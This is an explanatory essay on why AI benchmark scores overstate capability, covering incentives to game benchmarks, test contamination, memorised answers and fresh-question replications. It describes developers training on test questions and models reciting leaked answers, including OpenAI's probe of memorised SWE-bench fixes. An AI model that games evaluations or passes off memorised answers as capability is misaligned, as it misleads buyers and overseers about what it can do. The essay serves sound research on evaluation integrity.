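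Sensible buyers will discount the scores, which reduces the incentive to game them. Suppose that η and γ are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and that m is also 1. If developers are responding to a weight of β on scores, a buyer who wants the best estimate of capability, η, should count each point of score as 1/(1 + β²) points of capability. In equilibrium, buyers use the same weight that developers are responding to, so β = 1/(1 + β²), and β is about 0.68. Developers still game the scores in this equilibrium, and buyers allow for it.

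Frankel and Kartik show that buyers would do better still if they could all commit to a weight of about 0.59. Developers would game less, and the average squared error in judging them would fall from about 0.32 to 0.29. But once developers gamed less, their scores would be more informative, and a buyer could judge developers more accurately with a weight of about 0.74. Competing buyers therefore have trouble sticking to 0.59.

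*Muddled Information* also shows that letting more people see an action can make it less informative for those who already relied on it. A benchmark that researchers created to compare training methods could become less useful to them once investors start watching it, because developers then have more reason to prepare for it.

### A worked example

Suppose that

score = capability + s × test skill

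where s stands for how hard developers are pushing, and corresponds to mβ in Frankel and Kartik's version. Capability and test skill are independent and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 10 and 5. The variance of capability is then 100, and preparation adds 25s² to the variance of the scores. When a model scores above average, the share of its lead that we should credit to capability is

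100 / (100 + 25s²)

The table applies this to a model that scores 20 points above average.

| s | Variance of scores | Share due to capability | Expected lead in capability | Correlation of score and capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 125 | 80% | 16 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 200 | 50% | 10 | 0.71 |

The rest of the lead, 4 points when s is 1 and 10 points when s is 2, is the expected contribution of test skill. At s = 2, differences in scores reflect developers' skill at benchmarks as much as their models' capability.

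Preparation also spreads the scores out, so a 20-point lead is less unusual at s = 2 than at s = 0. But the result also holds when we compare equally unusual scores. A model that scores two standard deviations above average has an expected lead in capability of 20 points when s is 0, 17.9 when s is 1, and 14.1 when s is 2.

The example also treats capability and test skill as unrelated, which matters more. Frankel and Kartik expect them to go together in school testing, because richer families can pay for both good schools and test preparation. Richer AI companies may likewise have both better models and better preparation. If the correlation between the two is 0.5 and s is 1, a 20-point lead in score implies a lead of only about 14 points in capability, less than the 16 in the table. Yet the correlation between score and capability rises from 0.89 to 0.94, because the strongest models tend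 to get the biggest boosts, which exaggerates the gaps between models but does less to change their order. Scores then identify the best model more reliably than in the table, but overstate its lead by more.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Buyers and journalists pay most attention to the top-scoring model, and its score is likely to be the most misleading. A model usually comes first because it is strong on everything that raises the score, including skill at taking tests.

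In the worked example with s = 1, the best of 10 models will on average score about 17 points above the mean, but its capability will be only about 14 points above. The best of 100 will score 28 points above the mean, with capability about 22 points above. If s is 2, the best of 100 will score about 35 points above the mean, but only half of that lead will be capability. Without test skill, the capability of the best of 100 would be about 25 points above the mean, so a harder push to raise scores also leaves the buyer with a weaker model.

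The top-scoring model is still the best choice for a buyer who knows only the scores, but its lead in actual work is likely to be smaller than its lead on the test.

Selection has the same effect inside a company, even without any preparation for the test. Suppose a developer has ten equally capable versions of a model, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many variants privately and release only the best.

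### When everybody prepares equally well

If all developers were equally good at preparing models for a benchmark, preparation would raise every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. But a buyer who needed a model that could do 70 percent of such tasks might rely on one that scored 75 percent and could really do only 60. This year's better-prepared models would also seem to have improved on last year's, even if they were no more capable.

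Competition can push developers into this position. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English and French language models, includes a small game about contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. Each developer chooses how much benchmark data to include. Its reward depends on how far it exceeds the others' average, but contamination also has drawbacks, including some loss of the model's general ability. Nobody contaminates if that loss outweighs the gain in score, but if the gain is large enough, everyone contaminates to the same degree. Nobody is then ahead, and they are all worse off, like Caplan's concert audience after everyone has stood up.

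Developers probably differ in how well they prepare, so real scores should include some inflation common to all models and some that favours particular companies. A ranking can still be correct if the inflation is common to all models, but either kind invalidates a certificate, which has to indicate how well a model will perform.

### When preparation helps elsewhere

In their follow-up paper, Frankel and Kartik treat the extra effort as pure gaming, which produces nothing the observer wants. Brazil's national university entrance exam, the ENEM, shows what can happen when that assumption is wrong. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) studied the exam in *Stakes and Signals*. The government created it to measure the quality of high schools, but starting in 2009, the country's selective federal universities adopted it for admissions at different times. Similar pupils therefore took the same test with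 little at stake in one state and a place at a top university at stake in another.

When the stakes rose, the average score gap between private and public school pupils widened by about 10 percent. Private schools with a curriculum built around test preparation made especially large gains. The correlation between pupils' scores and whether they stayed in college and graduated still rose by roughly 10 to 30 percent, although critics of entrance exams would expect the scores to have become a worse guide to ability. The correlation also rose among students on the same college courses, so the increase wasn't just because scores now determined who got into which university. The results for earnings were inconclusive because the students had only just started work.

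Raising the stakes can improve the signal if the trait that drives preparation also contributes to success, as a small change to the worked example shows. Suppose that success at college depends on capability and on a trait that makes pupils good at preparing, such as diligence. At s = 0, the score reflects only capability, and its correlation with success is 0.89. The correlation rises to 1 at s = 1, because the score then reflects capability and the other trait in the same proportions as success does.

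Preparation could also have taught the pupils something useful. Reyes and colleagues found that private pupils did better on many kinds of questions, and that their biggest gains tended to be in the skills that best predicted how students did at college. This suggests that preparation taught pupils something rather than only revealing who was diligent, although the diligent pupils may also have learned the most.

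These findings are compatible with Jacob's from Chicago because Jacob asked whether the average gain on one test carried over to another, while Reyes and colleagues asked whether scores had become a better guide to who would succeed. In AI, the developers who are best at preparing for benchmarks may also be the best at training models generally. If so, stronger competition could make the rankings more accurate even as it inflated all the scores.

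### What each account predicts

The skill-building account, the signalling account and the possibility that scores reflect only test skill lead to different predictions. The last column covers a fresh matched test, which has new questions of the same kind and difficulty.

| Account | Does preparation raise performance elsewhere? | Do scores predict performance elsewhere? | What happens on a fresh matched test? |
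|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-building | Yes | Usually | Scores hold up |
| Signalling | No | Yes | Scores may fall, but the order of models mostly survives |
| Test skill | No | No | Scores fall by uneven amounts and the order changes |

The skill-building row says "usually" because preparation might improve every model but leave their scores too close together to separate them.

A fresh matched test will expose a model that has memorised the old answers, but not one that has learned a habit that suits both versions, such as the K2 model's habit of looking for every project in the same folder. Scores that hold up on new questions may therefore still reflect skill at the test's format, and only a test in a different format, or real work, can rule that out.

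Under both the signalling and test-skill accounts, preparing for a benchmark won't improve performance on other tasks, so a training experiment can't be used to distinguish between them. If a model that has practised for a benchmark does no better at different tasks than an unpractised copy, the practice didn't build transferable capability, but the benchmark may still rank models correctly. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to compare many models' scores with their performance on other work.

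Frankel and Kartik's model also predicts that as more buyers and investors care about a benchmark, its scores should become a poorer guide to capability, unless preparing for it also helps with other tasks or reveals something useful, as preparation seems to have done in Brazil. Researchers could test this by following one benchmark from before it became famous, or by comparing benchmarks that developers advertise with similar ones they ignore.

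## Do scores hold up on fresh questions of the same kind?

A model that has learned a kind of task should score about as well on a new set of matched questions as on the original benchmark. Scores often fall on the new questions, but leaked answers are only one possible reason.

### What a drop can mean

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the fall into three parts. Suppose a model scores S on the old test and S′ on the new one. Let A be its score on an endless supply of questions produced the way the old ones were, and B its score on an endless supply produced the way the new ones were. Then

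S − S′ = (S − A) + (A − B) + (B − S′)

S − A is inflation, which is large if the developer trained on the old questions, or tried many versions of the model on the test and kept the one that happened to do best. A − B is the difference in difficulty between the two ways of producing questions, which can be large even when researchers follow the original procedure closely. B − S′ is chance variation from which new questions were drawn.

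A big enough test nearly eliminates luck. With 10,000 new questions, chance will usually move a score by no more than one point either way. On a mathematics contest with 30 questions, a model that can solve 80 percent of such questions could score about 14 points higher or lower by chance. Running the model many times on the same 30 questions averages out the variation in its answers, but not the luck of which questions the examiners chose.

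A single model's score could fall on a new test because its old score was inflated or because the new questions are harder, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. If developers had gradually tuned their models to the old test, the newer models should have lost the most on the new one.

### Image recognition and school arithmetic

ImageNet is a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. By 2019 researchers had been competing on it for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs that had been uploaded to Flickr, the original source, at around the same time as the old ones. They paid online workers to check the new photographs under similar instructions, and ran dozens of models on both sets. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, and the best model dropped from 82.9 percent to 72.2 percent.

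The order of the models hardly changed. The top model came third on the new photographs, the fourth came first, and AlexNet, a famous early model, stayed in 64th place. A straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that had been 10 points better than another on the old photographs was about 11 points better on the new ones. If that lead had come from tuning to the old photographs, it should have shrunk or disappeared. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were probably harder.

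They also showed how easily this could happen. They built three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. The sets differed in how often the workers had picked each photograph as an example of its class. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one set, 3.2 points lower on another, and 2.1 points higher on the set of photographs that workers picked most often. A detail of the selection procedure could move scores by about 14 points, as much as the whole fall.

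In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues had five trained people label both the old and the new photographs. On the 590 object classes, people beat the best model by 4 percent on the old set and by 11 percent on the new one, so the new photographs were harder mainly for models. This is compatible with a possibility Recht and colleagues could not rule out, that years of tuning had raised every model's score on the old set by roughly the same amount without changing their ranking.

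In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo calls the ImageNet result "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks". The ranking of models held up when the questions changed once, but a ranking might not hold up if some developers train much harder for a test than others do.

GSM8K tests language models on arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model, and matched them to GSM8K on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and a new one picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, against 20 percent by guessing. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

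Scores fell by up to 8 percent on the new problems, and the falls varied by model family. Nearly all of the Mistral models and Microsoft's Phi models did worse, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no fall. Some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard had large falls, as we would expect if their developers had prepared mainly for the leaderboard. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to fall further, which suggests that some of its questions had leaked into their training data.

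Even the inflated scores mostly reflected capability. Phi-2 lost 6 points on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama model 25 times its size. Mistral Large, Mistral's strongest model, did no worse on them. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral took special care to keep the test out of its largest model's training data but not out of its other models'. They think a strong enough model learns the arithmetic anyway, so having seen the answers makes little difference to its score.

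### Questions newer than the model

Writing new questions by hand to match old ones is slow, but mathematics contests supply fresh problems every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on these problems within hours or days of each contest. It covered more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions in 2025.

They also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American contest for strong high school students, with 30 problems a year. One year's contest may be harder than the other's, so they adjusted for difficulty using human contestants' scores. If the contestants at a given percentile scored the same in both years, a model at that level should too. Many models did better on the 2024 problems than this predicted, often by 10 to 20 percent, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, by about 40 percent. On HMMT, a less famous contest run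 by students at Harvard and MIT, the gaps were much smaller.

The adjustment assumes that whatever makes a contest harder for teenagers also makes it harder for models, which may not be true. But it's hard to see why that assumption would fail for the AIME and roughly hold for HMMT. Exposure to the problems in training seems a more plausible explanation, since the AIME's fame gives its problems more chances to end up in training data. Inflation this uneven can also change which model looks better. Model rankings on different 2025 contests mostly agreed, with correlations above 0.8 among AIME, HMMT and a third contest, CMIMC.

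Some problems in new contests resemble older ones. The researchers found that eight AIME 2025 problems, most of them easy, closely resembled problems already online. A contest is also only guaranteed to be fresh for models released before it, and MathArena flags the scores of models released later.

The same project's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the following year's strongest models scored close to the maximum on the AIME 2026 (30 problems) and HMMT February 2026 (33 problems). GPT-5.5 scored 98 percent on the six proof problems of the 2026 USA Math Olympiad. The contests were only a few months old at the time, so developers had little opportunity to train on them. Memorising the problems can't explain much of these scores, although years of practice on similar contests might.

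The coding benchmark LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contest websites and sorts them by date, so that researchers can choose a recent period. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) used two periods, August 2024 to February 2025 and February to May 2025, and described the benchmark as "inherently preventing data contamination". Dates alone can't prevent contamination, because a March 2025 problem that is new to a model whose training data ends in January 2025 may not be new to a model trained in 2026.

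Sorting questions by date also doesn't keep their difficulty constant. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compares nine models on puzzles posted at different times, including 56 posted after April 2026. Several models did worse on those 56 than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. They may have memorised old answers, but the newest puzzles may also be harder. Three of the nine models have training data that extends to June 2026, so the latest puzzles weren't clearly new to them, yet their scores fell too. The sample is also small, so the standard error of each fall is about 8 points, and only the three largest falls were more than twice that.

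Scores can also fall after the training cutoff because models lack recent information that the task depends on. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can tell real academic citations from invented ones. It compares genuine citations from 2021–2023 with a later set of 448 entries, 300 of them genuine citations from 2024 and 2025. Most models mistook the later genuine citations for fakes more often than the earlier ones. Two Claude models whose training data extended further did not. The other models' training data probably lacked the newer papers, which would explain the additional errors. This fall is a real weakness rather than a correction of an inflated score, because it will affect anyone who uses those models to check recent citations.

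### Old problems with new numbers

Researchers can also keep an old problem and change its details. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 turn each problem into a small program that produces new versions with different numbers, names or wording and calculates the answers. Experts with doctorates in science or mathematics checked the 220 new AIME and Beyond-AIME items and accepted them all. The table shows the average scores of 16 models, mostly from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

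| Benchmark | Original problems | New versions | Score on originals | Score on new versions | Models whose score fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2,638 | 94.9% | 95.2% | 1 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 100 | 58.3% | 57.3% | 10 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 60 | 79.2% | 72.1% | 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 60 | 84.5% | 70.3% | 16 |

Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as the AIME, but far fewer people use it. If rewriting made problems harder in general, scores on Beyond-AIME should have fallen too. Scores on the AIME 2025 problems, which had been in circulation for less time than the 2024 problems, fell half as much. The results were similar when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions instead. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with particular AIME problems.

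This is probably the best recent evidence of inflation at contest level, but it rests on only 30 problems a year. Scores would fall 14 points across the 60 new versions if eight or nine of them went from always solved to never solved. The experts checked that each version was correct and kept the same computation, but that doesn't guarantee it was equally hard. Contest writers choose their numbers carefully, and other numbers can spoil a neat solution. In two failures the researchers describe, models reused a feature of the original solution, such as a square grid, in a version where it no longer applied. They may have remembered the original, or the general case may take more work.

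Cheng and colleagues suggest settling this by rewriting a contest held after all the models' training had ended. If familiarity causes the fall, scores on the original and rewritten versions should be about the same.

On AIME 2024, models' rankings on the original and new versions had a correlation of 0.81. That is fairly high, but GLM-4.6 dropped from a tie for fourth place to twelfth, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points, twice the average drop. Some reshuffling would have happened anyway. On GSM8K, where the average score barely changed, the correlation was only 0.71, probably because most of the models scored so close together that tiny differences could reorder them.

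Tests with altered problems can miss score inflation as well as exaggerate it. Balunovic and colleagues point out that an altered problem still requires the same line of reasoning as the original. A model that has memorised the method and can redo the arithmetic with different numbers will pass, but may still fail on a problem that needs a new idea.

### Questions the developer hasn't seen

The difficulty problem would disappear if benchmark designers wrote one large set of questions, split it at random, published one part and hid the other. The two parts would then differ in difficulty only by chance, and a model that did much better on the public part would almost certainly have done so because that part was public. Recht and colleagues wanted such a split for ImageNet but knew of none, so they had to collect new photographs.

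The hidden part of a benchmark is also hard to keep secret, because anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to its developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on questions received this way, but held back a few finished problems in case they did.

Governments have begun to run their own unpublished tests. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work. According to NIST, a 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

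In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's tests, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of tests therefore made a difference of roughly six months of progress.

Leaked questions could explain those six months, but so could the choice of tests or the settings used to run the model. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* notes that the model did especially well on two sets of mathematics contest problems from 2024 and 2025, as we might expect if it had seen them. However, CAISI's tests were not matched to DeepSeek's. They cover cybersecurity and abstract reasoning as well as mathematics, science and software, and DeepSeek may have published results in the areas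 where its model was strong. A developer can also run its model with settings that suit it. A buyer should still take the gap seriously, since it suggests that the published figures overstate how well the model compares with its rivals.

### Right once, or right every time

All the results so far are averages over questions. A company that wants to automate its invoices also needs to know whether a model that handles one invoice correctly will handle the next one, with a slightly different layout, and do so again tomorrow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this kind of reliability on questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model sees a neon sign and has to name the colour of the third letter of each word.

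The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of a newly written question and three close variants. On a single try, the top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, those five averaged 86 percent. The best model scored 92.4 percent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding on a family at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 points.

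The original questions were new too, so this drop doesn't come from moving from familiar questions to fresh ones. Most of it may come from the stricter scoring rule. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are scattered at random, it will get four questions in a row right only 89 percent of the time, even if it has memorised nothing.

Kelly and colleagues also used only original questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the results probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. Of the wrong answers, 73 percent involved reading images, which a company that receives scanned invoices might find more useful to know than the average score.

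Consistency matters most for a certificate. A model that succeeds on 97 percent of tries may be good enough for drafting text that someone will read anyway, but not for a process in which one mistake stops the whole batch. A single-try average can't distinguish a model that always fails the same 3 percent of tasks, which a company could send to a person, from one that fails at random 3 percent of the time.

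### Harder does not mean leaked

A lower score on a newer, harder benchmark doesn't measure how much the older score was inflated, because harder questions also lower scores. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both test models on fixing problems in real software projects, and scores on Pro are generally lower. If a model scored 80 percent on Verified and 56 percent on Pro, the gap would not show that 24 points of the Verified score came from having seen the answers.

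But Pro doesn't match Verified in language or difficulty. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that Verified has 500 tasks, all in Python, while Pro's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages and was designed to be harder. Even a model that had never seen a task from either would probably score lower on Pro.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that shows how much lower. Each question has a difficulty and each AI model has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If difficulties follow a bell curve that is equally wide on both tests, then

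Φ⁻¹(new score) = Φ⁻¹(old score) − d

Here d measures how much harder the new test is, and Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The table shows the results when d is 0.7 and no model has seen any of the questions.

| Score on the old test | Score on the harder test | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 12 points |
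| 80% | 56% | 24 points |
| 50% | 24% | 26 points |

The whole 24-point fall in the example could therefore come from harder questions rather than leakage. Even without leakage, some models lose more points than others, so a larger fall doesn't necessarily mean that a model memorised more.

Cheng and colleagues show how to separate the effect of difficulty from that of familiarity. Besides changing the numbers in old problems, they made some problems deliberately harder. For 14 of the AIME 2024 problems, they compared an ordinary set of these harder versions with a set that a language model had picked as the hardest. The average score was 68.7 percent on the ordinary set and 58.6 percent on the picked one. Both sets were equally new to every model, so the 10-point difference can't be due to familiarity. They applied the same method to AMO-Bench, a collection of olympiad problems that its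 designers had selected because strong models failed them, and scores rose from 31.8 percent to 44.6 percent. The new problems were easier than the originals. Leakage can't explain the rise, because it would inflate scores on the originals.

Scores on a coding benchmark also depend on the agent setup, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tested GPT-5.4 nano on Pro with two setups, and the model scored 37.4 percent with a plain command line and 52.1 percent with OpenAI's own Codex. The setup can even affect which model ranks higher. With the plain command line, Claude Opus 4.6 beat the full GPT-5.4 by 56.7 percent to 50.5, but in the two developers' own figures GPT-5.4 was ahead by 57.7 to 53.4. The gap between a developer's score on Verified and an independent score on Pro therefore mixes the effect of the setup with the effects of difficulty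 and leakage.

To estimate leakage in Verified, researchers would need new Python tasks from similar projects, as hard as the old ones and more recent than the models' training data. They would have to run every model on both sets with the same setup, ideally including a model that could not have seen the old tasks. If that model scored the same on both sets while the others scored lower on the new tasks, that would be good evidence that the others' scores on the old tasks were inflated.

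## How much of a score is remembered answers?

Besides writing fresh questions, researchers can look for leaked ones by searching the training data or checking what the model can recite. Finding a leak proves that the model was exposed to the questions, but not how many points the exposure added to its score, and most of the disagreement is about how many it added.

### How answers get into training data

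In the simplest kind of leak, the training data contains word-for-word copies of test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They found at least 49.5 percent of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the data used for reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

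Paraphrases are harder to find. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question, even if the wording differs. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1 percent sample of its pretraining data. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the problems they took from the programming contest site CodeForces. This definition is broad enough to count some ordinary teaching material as contamination. For example, one MBPP exercise is to flatten a list that contains other lists, which any programmer should know how to do.

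Solutions also leak through public discussion. If a benchmark uses bugs from public software projects, later versions of the code contain the fixes and the release notes describe them. A developer who trains on public code for good reasons will train on the answers too.

Finally, developers use earlier models to write training text for new ones. If the source material includes test questions, the new text can contain the same questions and answers, reworded or translated. A model that has memorized an answer can also reproduce it in the worked solutions it writes to train the next model.

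### How researchers look for leaks

An overlap search checks whether a run of words or characters from a test question also appears in the training data. GPT-3's developers looked for shared runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's looked for shared runs of 50 characters. Developers can then compare scores on the overlapping questions with scores on the rest. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's developers estimated that contamination might have added up to 8 points on one test of common sense, PiQA, and up to 14 on another, HellaSwag. It also reports that GPT-4's developers concluded that contamination had very little effect overall.

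Such a comparison can understate the problem. If the model has seen paraphrases of the supposedly clean questions, its scores on both groups are inflated and the gap between them looks small. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several developers' filters on the semantic duplicates they found. GPT-4's filter removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates, Olmo 3's removed 5.8 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5's removed 0.8 percent. Together, all the methods removed 11 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1 percent of the MBPP duplicates.

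Their own search compared texts by meaning and had a language model judge the closest pairs. It found far more duplicates, but still missed some that human checkers recognised. Any such search needs the training data, which most companies keep private.

Outsiders can instead show a model the opening of a test question and see whether it supplies the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the share of questions each model completed exactly.

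| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama 3.1-8B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Llama 3.1-8B, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Qwen completed the last 40 percent of half the questions in MATH-500, which nobody could do by guessing, so it must have seen many of them. Both models were released before the AIME 2025 took place, yet each completed a few of the exam's questions when given the first 80 percent, presumably because the endings were predictable. A researcher therefore needs a second model, or newer questions, to estimate how many completions to expect by chance.

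The table also shows that dates are useful. Changes in difficulty matter less for completions than for scores, because a model can recite a question without solving it. But a model may remember an answer without remembering the question's wording, and a developer can train a model not to recite.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated small models to test how well rewritten questions expose a leak. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing up to 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. When the researchers changed either the wording or the numbers in the questions, scores fell to practically zero, the same as for uncontaminated models.

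Rewriting a benchmark's questions is a less effective way to detect remembered answers if the model was trained on paraphrases of those questions. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which it had not been trained on, so even new MuSR questions might not have revealed the contamination.

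### What three companies' models could recite

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bugs and feature requests that programmers have already resolved in 12 public projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests. The original programmer's solution, which serves as the reference fix, is public.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company came to suspect contamination after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One involved Django, a toolkit for building websites. The hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

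OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, reference fix and hidden tests, so it could look for these details in the replies. Over 15 turns, it used earlier replies to plan its next attempt, and could change the question, the tested model's instructions and the first words of that model's reply. After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the task the reply contained and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5's questions could give away the answer, a further judge checked the "strong" cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

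All three models could reproduce a reference fix or exact details of a task, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence of memorization than others. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. Much of the fix follows from that, but the model also reproduced the fix's check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention.

Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, a package for astronomers. The reference fix deletes those lines, so any model attempting the task can read them in the old code, and GPT-5's question had already described the change. Claude had clearly memorised some of Astropy, but this would have given it little advantage on the task. Gemini's example is the strongest because, given only the task's ID, it produced the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers where the change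 belonged.

The probe therefore shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't measure how many points this added. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recite, or whether the models did better on those than on equally hard tasks they couldn't recite. The 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, so GPT-5.2 would have gained 6.2 points if it passed all of them from memory. That is about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. The actual gain could be smaller, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing details, or larger, because memory may also have helped it with ordinary tasks.

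OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software work, and stopped reporting scores on it. Its evidence is a good reason to distrust small improvements, but doesn't show that most of the score came from memory. Some of what the models remembered is also useful. A programmer who knows which version of Django added a parameter is better at working with Django, although that knowledge won't help with a company's private code.

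When OpenAI ran the same probe on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of memorization, and no model reproduced a complete fix. This is encouraging, but GPT-5 may have failed to find the questions that would draw out memorized answers.

### Qwen's rewards for nothing

Contamination can also mislead researchers about which training methods work. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers were surprised that Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Llama models gained little or got worse with random rewards.

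Wu and colleagues argue that the random rewards helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised. The training algorithm limits how far one update can move each token's probability, for example to 20 percent above or below its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit can take effect, and random rewards tend to push the probability up. For a token at 0.5, the limits of 0.4 and 0.6 can both take effect, and the pushes roughly cancel out. Training with random rewards therefore strengthens whatever the model is already confident about, including memorised answers.

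To test this, the researchers generated arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards made its performance collapse.

The experiment shows that correct rewards can teach a model more than recall. It is weaker evidence about why random rewards had worked on MATH-500, because long arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics. The researchers also had to give partial credit for answers close to the right one, which the usual method doesn't do. And some of the original gain came from Qwen learning to handle its official chat format, which had lowered its scores, rather than from any improvement in mathematics.

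Later work hasn't settled why random rewards raise Qwen's scores. *Checking the Checkers* lists two rival explanations: that random rewards strengthen Qwen's habit of reasoning in code, and that they can help any sufficiently strong model, including some outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites work that attributes the gains to quirks in training and evaluation. The leak is well established, and the random-reward gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. Memory probably accounts for a good part of the gains, but nobody has shown how much.

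### A leak that looked like progress

In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the consortium initially reported that Soofi S scored 9.6 points higher than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. Outsiders then found rephrased GPQA questions in the published training data, in both English and machine-translated German.

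The consortium's technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), explains the mistake. The team deliberately included paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks, but meant to use only the benchmarks' training sets. GPQA has no training set, and its test questions sit in a single file with the default label "train". The team's software selected files by label, so it picked up the test questions. An audit found the same error with three other benchmarks, none of which the team had used to evaluate the model.

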